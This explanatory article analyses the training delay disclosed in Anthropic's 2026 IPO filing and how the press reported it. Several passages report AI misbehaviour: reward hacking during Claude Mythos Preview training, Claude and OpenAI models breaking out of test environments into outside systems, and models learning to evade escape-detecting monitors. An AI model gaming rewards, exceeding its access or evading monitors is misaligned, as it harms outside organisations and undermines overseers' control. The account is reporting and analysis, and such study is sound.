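# The delay in model training disclosed in Anthropic's October 2026 IPO filing

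## How a frontier model is trained and what an IPO filing tells investors

Anthropic is a San Francisco company that develops the Claude family of AI models. Former leaders of OpenAI, now its main rival, founded it in 2021, and it first sold shares to the public in November 2026. Before an initial public offering (IPO), a company must file a long document describing itself with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator. Anthropic published its filing on 26 October 2026. Among the risks to investors, it disclosed that it had delayed pretraining a new frontier model by more than a month while it improved its protection against theft of model weights. A frontier model is one at or near the highest level of ability yet reached.

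Some news reports called the delay a pause or a halt in training. Whether either word is accurate depends on what exists and what is running when pretraining begins.

### The stages of training

Work on a new model starts well before training. Engineers collect text and other data, remove duplicates and junk, and split the rest into tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes and generates. Anthropic says the data for two of its 2026 models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, was a mix of public internet material, public and private datasets, and synthetic data, which computers generate for the purpose. Other engineers prepare the computing cluster, thousands of specialised chips connected closely enough to work on a single calculation for weeks. Security work can also happen at this stage, including deciding who may log in to the cluster, what traffic may leave it, and where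 it stores its files.

Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training. The model begins as a huge collection of random numbers. A training program feeds it a stretch of text, and the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The program compares these probabilities with the actual next token and computes an error, normally the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. A probability of one half gives an error of 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred gives an error of 4.6. The program then adjusts every number in the model slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats the process over trillions of tokens. The model learns grammar, chemistry and Python without anyone programming them in, because they help it predict the next token.

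Anthropic tells investors that training a frontier model can take weeks or months and cost many millions of dollars, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026).

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. It is a poor assistant because it may well respond to a question with more questions, since lists of questions are common on the internet. Developers usually train it next on examples of good answers and then by reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and a program makes the behaviour that led to success more likely. Developers can also build several successive products on one base model, so a company can keep releasing better models for a while without pretraining a new one.

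In reinforcement learning (RL), a model practises in an RL environment, which is a set of tasks, tools and scoring rules. One for programming might contain broken software, a terminal for repairing it, and hidden tests that decide the score. The scoring is the weak point. Fortune (2026) describes "reward hacking", in which a model learns to get the reward in a way its trainers did not intend, such as cheating on an assessment.

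*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which Anthropic posted on 31 August, gives a good example. In February, during reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview, staff noticed the model writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks where nobody had mentioned a reviewer. It also kept adding caveats to earn a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, returned to a copy of the model saved before the habit had formed, changed the training environments and resumed.

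By that spring Anthropic was producing new environments faster than it could vet them. In April it froze all changes to its production environments for roughly a month. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of those environments for problems ranging from reward hacking to misconfiguration.

Testing overlaps with all of this and continues afterwards. For Claude Opus 5, another 2026 model, Anthropic reports evaluations in areas including software engineering, mathematics, work by several agents at once and healthcare. Developers also test for dangerous abilities and misbehaviour. Release can come weeks or months after training ends, so a model's release date is a poor guide to when its pretraining began. Fortune (2026) learned of Mythos in late March from a leaked draft blog post, which said Anthropic had already finished training it. The company was still testing the model at the time.

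### Model weights, and when there is something to steal

Model weights are the numbers that training adjusts. They store everything the model has learned, and anyone who copies them and has enough computing power can run the model. The weights do not include most of the protections around the model. Anthropic says Mythos 5 and Fable 5 have the same weights. Fable 5, the version for the general public, has extra safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and Mythos 5 went only to vetted partners. A thief who took the weights would get the model without those extra safeguards.

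A model's weights exist from the first second of pretraining, but they start out random and worthless and gain value as the run goes on. Training programs save complete copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals, partly so that a chip failure doesn't force a restart from zero. When Anthropic discarded three days of training in February, staff could go back only because they had a checkpoint from the middle of the run.

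A company that fears theft therefore has something to guard from fairly early in pretraining, long before it has a product. That gives it a reason to finish its security work before the run starts. If it stops halfway instead, the partly trained weights are already on its machines. (The weights of its existing models are on its machines in either case, and postponing the next model does nothing for those, though better security may.)

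### Postponing, stopping and suspending

A hypothetical schedule with three months of pretraining, two of reinforcement learning and one of testing could be interrupted for one month in different ways.

| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Month 5 | Month 6 | Month 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No interruption** | Pretraining | Pretraining | Pretraining | RL | RL | Testing | Release |
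| **Start of pretraining postponed** | Preparation | Pretraining | Pretraining | Pretraining | RL | RL | Testing |
| **Pretraining stopped under way** | Pretraining | Stopped | Pretraining | Pretraining | RL | RL | Testing |
| **Some RL environments suspended** | Pretraining | Pretraining | Pretraining | RL, fewer tasks | RL | Testing | Release |

Postponing the start of a training run for a month and pausing the run for a month delay the model equally. If the start is postponed, the new model has no weights yet, and the chips can do other work, such as reinforcement learning on an older base model or answering customers. Pausing a run already underway leaves a partly trained model in storage and, probably, a cluster idle until training resumes. Suspending some reinforcement learning environments is less disruptive because training continues on the remaining tasks, and the release date may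 not change.

A postponement is also harder for outsiders to check. Its length is the gap between the planned and actual start dates, and the plan is usually private. If a company never announced a date, outsiders have to rely on the company's own report of how long the delay was.

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. In response, Anthropic suspended its higher-risk reinforcement learning (RL) environments on unreleased models for several weeks ("the RL pause") and built a monitor to catch a model trying to break out of its test environment. By the end of August, most RL had resumed, but some high-risk environments were still awaiting manual review. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) correctly described the pause as partial. It also noted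 that the leading companies had settled on a gentler term, "pacing", for slowing AI development so that safety work can keep up, and that none of them was stopping.

In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, along with four other services. OpenAI then paused parts of its training for two weeks. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company was still holding back its largest planned RL runs when the two weeks ended. Those runs had not started, so this part of the "pause" was a delay. OpenAI also adopted a rule for stopping runs already under way. Monitoring tools must alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and staff must pause the run immediately if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

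On 30 November 2026, about a month after the IPO filing, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei announced that the company had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January (the November postponement). Amodei wrote "delayed", but StanislavKrym (2026), who quoted the passage the same day on the discussion forum LessWrong, used "paused" in the post's title, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*.

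### The S-1 and the road to the stock market

Anthropic disclosed the delay in an S-1, the registration statement that a company files with the SEC before it sells shares to the public. Most of the document is the prospectus, which describes the company's business, finances, owners and risks to potential investors.

A company can submit a draft registration statement confidentially and get comments from SEC staff before making it public. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had done so, without setting a price or a number of shares. It filed the public version on 26 October. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) still has blanks for both figures and a notice that the information is incomplete and may change. Nobody may sell the shares until the SEC declares the statement effective.

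Companies therefore amend an S-1 up to the sale. FutureSearch's *On what date will Anthropic price its initial public offering (IPO)?*, a page on a forecasting site, worked out the timetable from the rules. Because Anthropic had used the confidential filing process, it could not begin its roadshow, the round of meetings at which a company pitches its shares to investors, before 10 November. Its accounts to 30 June would become too old to use on 12 November, so it would have to amend the filing with third-quarter figures and probably could not set a price before 18 or 19 November.

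On 18 November Anthropic priced its IPO at $83 a share, above its proposed range, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). Trading began on the Nasdaq on 19 November under the symbol ANT, and EconoTimes reported that the shares opened 34% above the IPO price.

SEC review mostly does not involve checking the facts in a prospectus. The SEC's staff read for gaps and unclear disclosure, but they do not visit data centres to confirm when a training run began. The cover of Anthropic's filing carries the standard warning that the SEC has not approved the shares or passed judgement on the accuracy of the prospectus, and that claiming otherwise is a crime. Companies keep their prospectuses accurate mainly because they could be sued over them.

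### Why companies list harms that have already happened

In the risk factors section of a prospectus, a company tells investors what could harm it. Anthropic's section takes up more than 90 of the document's 335 pages and runs to about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). Many of the risks are ordinary, such as the loss of key staff, regulation and a shortage of computing power (Ortutay and Condon, 2026, *Artificial intelligence giant Anthropic files papers to sell shares to the public*). Others are less ordinary, including the possibility that advanced AI poses "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

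The length is a response to legal liability. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought the shares can sue if the registration statement misstated an important fact or left out one needed to keep it from being misleading. They do not have to prove intent to deceive when they sue the company itself. Because a missing warning can cost the company far more than an extra one, lawyers include nearly everything they can think of.

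Liability also explains why the warnings mix past events with possible future ones. If a company warns that something may happen when it knows it already has, the warning can mislead investors. In 2019, Facebook paid $100 million to settle SEC charges that it had presented misuse of its users' data as a hypothetical risk for more than two years after learning that a firm had misused the data.

The filing therefore describes past problems alongside possible future ones. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented". The company admits, as Mills notes, that it once underestimated how much computing power it would need, and warns that it could overestimate next time and be left paying for idle machines. It also discloses that four of its models gained unauthorised access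 to other organisations' systems during security evaluations.

The commentary site The State of AI argues that a prospectus gives Anthropic's warnings more weight. For years, talk of catastrophe had no downside for the company and helped set it apart from competitors, but risk factors are legal representations to people deciding whether to buy the stock. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, however, the AI blogger Mowshowitz (2026) calls S-1s mostly repetitious boilerplate, though with some parts that count, and thinks Anthropic tried to sound normal in this one by playing down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety. Mills, by contrast, considered the filing's risk factors the wildest in IPO history.

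A risk factor can include both warnings about what may happen and statements about what has happened, and the statements deserve more trust. A warning that something "may slow our progress" is almost worthless as evidence, because a careful lawyer would include it whatever the managers believed. A statement that a delay happened, and how long it lasted, is either true or false, and a false one invites a lawsuit. But the company legally has to disclose only what matters to an investor. It doesn't have to name the model, give the dates or explain its reasoning, as long as the omission doesn't mislead.

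The delay is an odd item for such a list. EconoTimes reports it alongside a warning that safety measures may slow Anthropic's progress against its competitors and affect its revenue growth. For investors, then, the harm that has already happened is the safety measure itself, the company's choice not to start training for a month or more.

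## What the prospectus says was delayed, why and for how long

Anthropic delayed pretraining a new frontier base model by more than a month to protect its model weights and other intellectual property from theft. It disclosed almost nothing else about the delay.

*Anthropic files for IPO and discloses delay in AI training* (2026), a short article that Radar Digital published on the day of the filing, gives the fullest report of the passage. EconoTimes also covered it on 19 November, the first day of trading. Both outlets paraphrase Anthropic's sentence without quoting it, so the exact verbs may be the reporters' own. The substance is more certain because the two accounts agree on it.

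Anthropic had since revised the document. Radar Digital took revenue for the first half of 2026 from the October version, while by 19 November EconoTimes was citing revenue for nine months. The SEC declared the registration statement effective on 18 November, according to Anthropic's (2026) announcement of the share price. If EconoTimes also used the updated version for its report on the delay, the passage was still there when people bought the shares. EconoTimes doesn't name the model or give any dates from the passage.

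### A new base model, more than a month late

The term "base model", which comes from EconoTimes, narrows the delay to the next base model and any products the company planned to build on it. The delay did not, at least directly, hold up further training of older base models.

Delaying a run by a month ordinarily means starting it a month late. The phrase could conceivably describe a run that stopped halfway and finished a month late, but neither outlet mentions a run under way, discarded work or a restart.

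Radar Digital reports two concerns behind the delay. One is that somebody could copy the weights out of Anthropic's computers. The other is intellectual property, a wider category that would normally include the training code, the recipe for mixing the data, and experimental results showing which methods work. Stolen weights would give a thief one working model, which newer models will overtake. Stealing the methods would not provide a model immediately, but a thief with enough chips could use them to train one and keep improving it.

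Model weights and training methods also pose different security problems. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, fills two terabytes. Moving that much data out of a building takes time and shows up in network traffic if anyone is monitoring it, whereas a good training method might fit in an email. Controlling who can log in to which systems helps protect both, but limits on outgoing traffic mostly protect the weights.

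According to Radar Digital, Anthropic made the decision because it judged that it needed better defences. Neither outlet reports that a theft or attempted theft prompted it.

An outsider can check the length of the delay more easily than its cause, which Anthropic said was security. Big training runs are delayed for many reasons, including late chips and data that isn't ready, and several can apply at once. Anthropic's lawyers would presumably have objected if the real cause had been late chips, but a chip shortage could also have contributed.

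"More than a month" gives only a minimum. It most naturally means one to two months, and neither report narrows it further. The phrase could literally cover five months, but a delay that long is difficult to believe because the wording would then badly mislead investors.

Both outlets describe the delay in the past tense, so Anthropic had already held the run back for over a month by 26 October. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that a start planned for November was pushed back by at least six weeks. That postponement is difficult to equate with the delay in the prospectus, because November had not begun when Anthropic filed.

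The past tense does not show that the delayed run had started, because a company five weeks into an open-ended delay could truthfully report that it had delayed the run by more than a month.

### What Anthropic left out

Anthropic did not identify the model, say when the delay took place, or state whether it changed the launch schedule, according to Radar Digital.

Without the model's name, an investor cannot tell whether the delayed model was already earning money when the company filed or had yet to finish training. The difference matters for valuing the shares, because the cost of the delay would already be in the accounts in the first case but still to come in the second.

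The missing dates matter more for understanding the decision. Anthropic's stated reason fits a delay early in the year, before the July incidents, but it also fits one in August or September, when every large AI company was under pressure to show restraint.

A month's delay to the start of pretraining did not necessarily delay the release by a month. Anthropic could have made up time by giving the run more chips or by cutting back the reinforcement learning that follows. It could also have shortened the testing, though that would be odd after a delay made for security. Or it could have released the model a month later.

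Neither report describes the security work itself or says what Anthropic had to finish before the run could start.

The same filing describes the July incidents in much more detail. Radar Digital reports from that passage the cause, how long the models' unauthorised sessions lasted, what one of the models did, and whom Anthropic told afterwards. The difference is unsurprising, because the incidents affected other organisations and were already public, while the delay was an internal scheduling decision. If the filing had named the model and given the dates, competitors could also have estimated how far along Anthropic was with its next generation.

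### The warnings around the delay

The filing warns generally that safety measures may slow Anthropic relative to its competitors. According to Radar Digital, it also includes a warning more closely related to the delay, that interruptions for security may delay revenue and harm the company's competitive position.

Delayed revenue and a weaker competitive position are separate harms. If a model comes out a month late and customers wait for it, the company earns much of the revenue a month late. If a competitor releases something better during that month, some customers leave, and the company may never earn that revenue. Neither outlet reports Anthropic saying that this delay caused either harm.

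Elsewhere in the risk factors, Anthropic warns that any safety-related incident or controversy, regardless of fault, "could prove significantly damaging to our business" (quoted in Lansing 2026, *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*). Anthropic is therefore telling investors that both precautions and failures of precaution may cost them money. It doesn't say which cost is likely to be larger, and a risk section wouldn't normally include such an estimate.

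Claude models write a large and growing share of Anthropic's code and increasingly do its research, including safety research. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company's warning that misbehaving models could "introduce vulnerabilities into our systems or into the training of future models". This warning bears on the security work because, if models write part of the software that guards the weights, protecting the weights from theft depends partly on how well those models behave. Anthropic adds that models have become better at concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment may decline.

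Anthropic also warns about delays that a government might impose. Lansing quotes its admission that the frontier AI regulation it campaigns for could "affect how and when we develop or release new models". That passage is about future law, not the delay to this training run, which Anthropic chose itself.

Buyers of the shares would have little say over the next such decision. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of other people the company affects. EconoTimes reports a warning in the prospectus that these duties may conflict with financial performance and could affect the value of the Class A shares, which are the ones sold to the public.

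According to the cover of Anthropic's filing, a trust whose members are meant to have no financial stake in the company can generally elect a majority of the board. A company owned by the seven founders casts 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally, including the election of the remaining directors. Investors who think a month's delay is too expensive therefore cannot outvote the people who decide on it, though they can sell their shares.

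### The suspended tests and training environments

Anthropic describes another stoppage in the same filing, the RL pause, which is easy to confuse with the training delay. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) mentions the training delay and the July incidents in one headline, so a reader could easily think the incidents caused the delay.

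A misconfiguration in cybersecurity tests with an outside partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. The four models' unauthorised sessions on other organisations' systems lasted between 10 and 34 hours. Anthropic informed those involved and found no evidence that the models had deliberately tried to escape human oversight or coordinated with one another.

The four models in the filing were probably involved in the three incidents from Anthropic's 30 July report, with more than one model involved in one of them. Anthropic's post of 31 August counts those three incidents and adds a fourth, which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported on 4 August. The filing's count probably doesn't include the model in the British test, because the institute had given it internet access on purpose, whereas Radar Digital attributes the four models'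 access to a misconfiguration.

Anthropic first paused external cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models and, more briefly, its own internal evaluations. It had been relying largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, and it used the pause to add others. It moved its riskiest internal tests into better-isolated sandboxes, which are computing environments closed off from real systems. It also built a classifier, a program that detects when a model is trying to break out or has unexpectedly found an internet connection. The classifier then blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

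Anthropic also ran automated checks on records of recent internal tests. It found no case of a model breaking out of a sandbox to reach outside resources that were off limits. It found several misconfigurations that models had used, but none led to a compromise of outside systems.

Both kinds of evaluation were running again by 31 August, though outside testers had to accept new conditions first. By default, their tests must have no internet access, their instructions must state what the model may and may not touch, and a monitor must watch each run as it happens.

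The pause in reinforcement learning (RL) lasted several weeks, and Anthropic told Axios that it wanted the time to deploy real-time monitoring and harden its sandboxes. Monitoring is harder in training than in testing, where the classifier only has to catch the model misbehaving. In RL the model learns from every attempt, so if a flag from the classifier lowers its score, it may learn to avoid the flag and keep the behaviour that triggered it. Anthropic says it modified the training version of the classifier to avoid encouraging evasion. This extra problem may partly explain why the RL environments were off for weeks and the internal tests only briefly.

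Anthropic also suspected that training had helped cause the incidents. It hypothesized that flawed environments, in which a model can cheat or can only succeed by cheating, teach the model to pursue a high score by whatever means work. To test this, staff trained a model on 80 real environments with such flaws. In simulations based partly on the summer's incidents at Anthropic and OpenAI, this model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. The same model before that training, and several of Anthropic's public models, misbehaved less.

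The experiment supports the idea that bad environments can produce this kind of behaviour. It can't show that they produced the July incidents, and Anthropic claims only that the environments and the incidents were probably partly related. The result is still a reason to review risky environments before training a model in them again.

Some of the high-risk environments still suspended on 31 August were waiting for an updated classifier rather than a manual review. Anthropic does not say when the RL pause began. If it began around 30 July, the environments back in use by the end of August were suspended for less than five weeks, which may be almost as long as the delay.

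The similar lengths are a poor reason to treat the two as one event. A model in pretraining has no tools and takes no actions, so it cannot get into anyone's computer, and a monitor for escape attempts would have nothing to detect. Protecting the weights from theft does little to secure a test environment that someone has left connected to the internet. Anthropic also distinguishes the two problems in its August post. It says its internal security was not a factor in the 30 July incidents, and it lists theft of weights and intellectual property separately from the risk of its own models hacking their way out.

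That post covers the RL pause and a company-wide security effort that began in April, but it doesn't mention a postponed pretraining run. It also covers the April freeze on changes to RL environments, which was unrelated to theft, though its length alone might make it look like the delay.

| | The delay | The RL pause |
|---|---|---|
| **Stage** | Pretraining of a new frontier base model | Reinforcement learning on unreleased models, in higher-risk environments only |
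| **Reason** | Better protection against theft of model weights and intellectual property | Time to add real-time monitoring and harden sandboxes after models accessed outside systems |
| **Length** | More than a month | Several weeks, and longer for some environments |
| **What resumed** | Start date of the run not disclosed | Most RL by 31 August 2026, with some high-risk environments still suspended |

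## How the delay was reported and the three ways it was read

Anthropic's filing contained more obvious news than a delay in training. The listing looked likely to be the largest ever, and the company told prospective shareholders that its technology might endanger humanity. Radar Digital, Hindustan Times and, weeks later, EconoTimes still put the delay in a headline, but their wording differed so much that readers could come away with different ideas of what Anthropic had done.

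### "Delay" and "pause"

Radar Digital reported a "delay of more than a month in training new model" in its headline. Like Anthropic, it gave only a minimum length. The headline leaves out "pretraining", so someone who read nothing else might think a run took a month longer than planned, but the article uses the word in its first paragraph.

The article's exact wording is weak evidence because the text appears to be a translation from Portuguese, one of the three languages in which the site publishes. The English version begins "A Anthropic filed", with the Portuguese definite article left before the company's name. Anthropic's sentence was probably translated from English into Portuguese and back again. Radar Digital also paraphrases a warning that "interruptions related to security" may delay revenue. Someone looking for signs of a halted run could read "interruptions" as one, but after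 two translations the word is poor evidence of what Anthropic wrote.

Hindustan Times posted its story shortly before midnight in India, early afternoon in New York, under a headline about a "month-long AI training pause and security failures involving four AI models". Taken literally, "pause" means that a run was already under way, but neither of the two outlets that describe the passage in detail reports this.

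"Pause" also has a political history. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from powerful technology, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months while experts worked out shared safety rules. Anthropic postponed only one of its own training runs, and did so to keep thieves out, but readers who remember the letter could take the headline to mean that the company had done a month of what the campaigners wanted.

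The filing does describe a pause, in RL. Hindustan Times may have combined the two events, taking the word "pause" from this one and the length from the other, though that is a guess. Or the newspaper may simply have used "pause" and "delay" interchangeably, since the text accompanying its photograph refers to "AI training delays".

The headline's "month-long" gives Anthropic's minimum as the actual length of the delay. If the company held the run back for seven weeks, the headline understates the delay by more than a third.

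The word "and" is probably the most misleading part, because putting a training pause next to security failures suggests that the failures caused the pause. The phrase "involving four AI models" can also be read as applying to both, which would mean that Anthropic paused four models, when the filing reports a delay to one. "Security" can refer to either theft from Anthropic or break-ins by its models.

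Radar Digital covers both subjects briefly without confusing them. It too mentions the break-ins directly under its headline, but further down it puts them under a separate heading and attributes them to a separate cause.

EconoTimes ran the headline closest to the substance of the disclosure, "Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month", which gives both the minimum length of the delay and the reason for it. The only oddity is that the wording makes it seem that the safeguards themselves delayed the training, when Anthropic's managers decided to delay it, but the article's first sentence corrects this.

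By then the disclosure was 24 days old. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Flags Potential AI Harms and Business Costs* (2026), published on 30 October by the same reporter, had opened with possible harm to people and costly consequences for the company. The delay reached the headline on the afternoon the shares began trading, too late for anyone who had bought at the offer price, though the information had been public since October.

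### What the other outlets led with

The warnings about humanity dominated the coverage, but they were not new. A draft of the prospectus had leaked a month earlier, and *Anthropic's leaked IPO prospectus details steep losses, rapid growth* (Nolan, 2026) had already reported Anthropic's fear that AI could end humanity. Reporters who opened the public version on 26 October already knew to look for these warnings.

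Ortutay and Condon of the Associated Press (AP) led with what could be the biggest IPO in history and with Amodei's warning of an existential threat. The version of their story timed at 9.53 that morning in New York doesn't mention the delay to one of Anthropic's own frontier models, which is a little surprising because they devote a whole section to calls for an AI slowdown. They describe Amodei's September essay, which urged the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and they note his point that Anthropic was already carrying out part of his plan alone, which would have been an obvious place to mention the delay.

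Mills also left out the delay. Axios posted that article one minute before the AP version and was still updating it at lunchtime. It opens with the extreme warnings and also covers the models' break-ins, AI behaviour resembling blackmail and $750 billion in computing commitments.

Both omissions have a plausible innocent explanation. At 250 words a minute, the risk factors alone take more than four and a half hours to read. Reporters with a morning deadline were presumably searching the document for things they expected to find, and a postponed start date seems less newsworthy than human extinction.

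AFP, the French news agency, focused more on money. Its 26 October report, published by Deccan Chronicle as *Anthropic Unveils IPO Filing Showing Soaring Sales And AI Risks* (2026), treated the listing as a test of whether the AI boom can deliver profits. The risks it mentioned at the start ranged from Anthropic's conflict with the Trump administration to AI systems acting on their own. The headline of another AFP story, published a day later by The Jakarta Post as *Anthropic points to AI dangers, soaring sales in $100b IPO filing* (2026), put the dangers before the sales.

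Other newsrooms shifted their emphasis in a similar way. On the day of the filing, CBS News published *Anthropic files for IPO, touting AI's ability to "improve how humans live"*. The next day it published *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, whose full headline includes a question about what could possibly go wrong. AP's later version, which appeared as SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Files for Potentially the Biggest IPO Ever* (2026), kept the size of the listing and Amodei's warning in the headline, with a summary about a string of hacking incidents by rogue AI agents. ABC News led with the possibility of "catastrophic or existential risk to humanity" and the unusual number of pages about risk.

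A second Fortune article, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026), picked out five risks that stood out, starting with Anthropic's models going rogue and including the company's fight with the Pentagon and possible nationalisation. Axios covered the politics in a separate story. According to Political Wire's *Anthropic Warns of Trump Backlash in IPO Filing* (2026), which quotes the opening of that story, Anthropic told investors that it might remain a target of the administration because of its positions on AI safety, and that it had no plans to change its behaviour.

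Commentators had the same interests. Lansing wrote about regulation and political spending, and none of Mowshowitz's ten takeaways from the filing concerns the delay. So the three main readings of the delay each rest largely on what people have said about Anthropic in general.

### Safety before speed

On the most favourable reading, Anthropic did what it has long told other companies to do. It judged that its defences against theft were too weak for its next model, and it delayed training until they improved. Anyone who stole the weights could run the model without Anthropic's safeguards, so the company accepted the delay even though a month can decide who has the best model.

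The lack of publicity supports this reading, because companies that act for show usually publicize what they do. Anthropic described its security and alignment work at length on 31 August without mentioning a postponed pretraining run. If the delay had already happened, the company passed up an easy chance to take credit for it. It later disclosed the delay in a document meant to warn investors.

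The delay may also have come at a bad time. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic struggled against OpenAI in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic's revenue grew "only" 45% in those three months, and several Claude models had disappointed users. If the delay fell in or shortly before that quarter, Anthropic held back a new model when one could have helped it compete.

Amodei comes closest to holding this reading. EconoTimes reported that when trading began, he said Anthropic would not let business or political pressure set the pace of AI development. Its article on the delay also quotes his September essay, in which he wrote that "building it too fast is reckless" and argued that companies can pursue commercial success while competing on safety. The article also cites a 2003 piece in *The California Tech* in which he warned scientists against becoming "amoral technicians". These quotations make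 the delay look like a matter of principle, but nothing EconoTimes quotes from him refers to it, so the connection is an inference from his wider argument.

Mowshowitz offers some unexpected support for the view that the delay was a real sacrifice. He complains that Anthropic is "downplaying their willingness to pay real costs for safety" in the filing, which implies that the company is more willing to make sacrifices for safety than it tells shareholders. If he is right, the filing's brief mention of the delay, which gives no names, could be another case of Anthropic hiding a sacrifice from people who might object to it. But one would also expect a brief mention if the delay had been trivial.

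The main difficulty is that the delay was short. In the essay, as Ortutay and Condon quote it, Amodei hoped that slowing down might allow "even an extra year or two" for work on alignment. A delay of one to two months at one company is between a twenty-fourth and a sixth of that. Anthropic used the time to improve security, which is useful but does not make a model's behaviour any safer.

### Protecting the product

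On the second reading, Anthropic delayed training to protect its own business rather than as a sacrifice for the public, much as a jeweller might keep a new shop closed until the safe arrives. Anthropic sells its models, and Mills reports that the company acknowledges its success depends in large part on developing the best frontier intelligence. A thief who copied the weights would have the product without paying for the training. Any company selling such models would protect the weights, whether or not it worried about catastrophe.

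The stated reason fits this account well. Anthropic wanted to protect its intellectual property as well as its weights, and makers of jet engines and soft drinks also guard their trade secrets. Anthropic had particular reason to check its security because it was preparing to sell shares at a valuation above a trillion dollars.

The same reading explains why the delay became public. Securities law rewards disclosure, so on this view the passage is evidence that Anthropic had competent lawyers, and its wording would be the same whether the managers had acted from conscience or self-interest.

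Lansing argues that being vocal about danger is good public relations for Anthropic because it makes the company look trustworthy to a suspicious public, and that supporting particular safety laws gives the company something tangible to point to. Lansing also thinks Anthropic has "more incentive than ethics" to reduce the danger. These remarks are about existential risk and the company's lobbying, so applying them to the delay is an inference, though a natural one.

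Lansing suggests that some of Anthropic's candour was compliance with the law, even before the filing became public. In September Amodei publicly affirmed the concerns of a whistleblower from his own company, and Lansing comments that he could hardly have denied them when a draft S-1 on file confirmed them. However, Lansing overstates the legal duty by saying that companies must tell the whole truth in these documents, when they have to disclose only what matters to investors.

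The second reading is stronger as an argument about self-interest than as one about public relations. A company seeking praise would have named the model, given the dates and issued a press release. Anthropic disclosed the delay among more than 90 pages of risks, and neither AP's morning story nor Axios mentioned it.

A company can also have both commercial and safety reasons for the same decision. A single theft could hurt Anthropic's shareholders and give a hostile government a dangerous model. To show that the motive was commercial, a critic would need to show that Anthropic would not have waited for safety alone, and the fact that it also had money to lose does not prove that.

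### A choice that binds nobody

The third reading is that the delay was voluntary, so even if Anthropic acted with the best intentions, it could choose not to delay the next run. An opinion piece on the AI news site Implicator made the general point that the warnings in Anthropic's filing bind no one. That is true of risk factors in general, because a company doesn't promise in them to prevent the harms it describes. The objection doesn't cast doubt on whether the delay happened, but it does mean that investors and the public learned about a past delay without receiving any commitment about future ones.

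The next decision may be harder. Mills quotes Anthropic's admission that its models' abilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" matching safety measures, and points out that shareholders will now press the company to build better models than its competitors. Anthropic had no public shareholders when it made the decision described in the filing.

Mowshowitz takes a similar view of the company's intentions. He concludes that Anthropic will not slow frontier development on its own. He writes that it will let outside evaluators work inside the company but wants the rest of the slowdown to apply across the industry or not at all. He also reads the business plan as "closing the loop", meaning using AI to build better AI. He reports Anthropic's claim that it will lose to its rivals if it does not manage this, which gives the company a strong reason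 not to wait if it believes the claim.

The delay is hard to reconcile with Mowshowitz's first point, since Anthropic did hold back a frontier run by itself. It may not count as pacing, because its purpose was to finish security measures rather than to give alignment research more time. Or Mowshowitz may have overstated the point. He published it on 28 October, a month before Anthropic announced the November postponement.

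He sees little in the company's governance that would force a different choice. He says the founders can run Anthropic indefinitely and, together with the employees, can overrule the trust meant to represent the public interest. The trust would take over once enough founders had left, but he describes it as a body for good governance rather than AI safety.

Lansing adds that Anthropic does not want to lose control over regulation, and cites a Politico report on a bill the company has been quietly promoting in Congress. The bill would let the government block the release of a model that posed an imminent risk of killing more than 50 people. As described, that power applies to release, so the bill would not have required Anthropic to secure its weights before pretraining.

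Defenders of the first reading can fairly reply that a voluntary delay is better evidence of Anthropic's character than an ordered one. If a regulator had ordered the delay, outsiders would have learned nothing about the company's priorities, since even a reckless company obeys orders when the penalty is large enough. But character is a weaker protection than a rule, particularly when the owners, the competitors and the amount of money involved are all changing. A reader could accept that Anthropic behaved well and still not rely on it to do so again.

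### Where the readings part

Four disputed points decide how much of each reading survives.

One open question is which model Anthropic delayed, and when. A delay in the spring, before the July break-ins and perhaps before the confidential draft of the S-1, would be harder to explain as a response to bad publicity or as preparation for a share sale. A delay in September would have coincided with Amodei's essay. Anthropic could have been following his advice, or the delay could have been just a convenient illustration of it.

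The first two readings disagree most directly about Anthropic's motive. Theft threatens both the public and the company, so it would help to know what Anthropic would have done if only one had been at risk, as with a model that was dangerous in the wrong hands but worth little money, or one that was valuable but harmless.

How much Anthropic gave up matters because putting safety before speed is impressive only if it slows the company down. If Anthropic left thousands of chips idle and lost customers to OpenAI, the delay was a sacrifice, whatever the company's motives were. If the chips spent the month on other work and the model came out on time, the delay was closer to a scheduling change.

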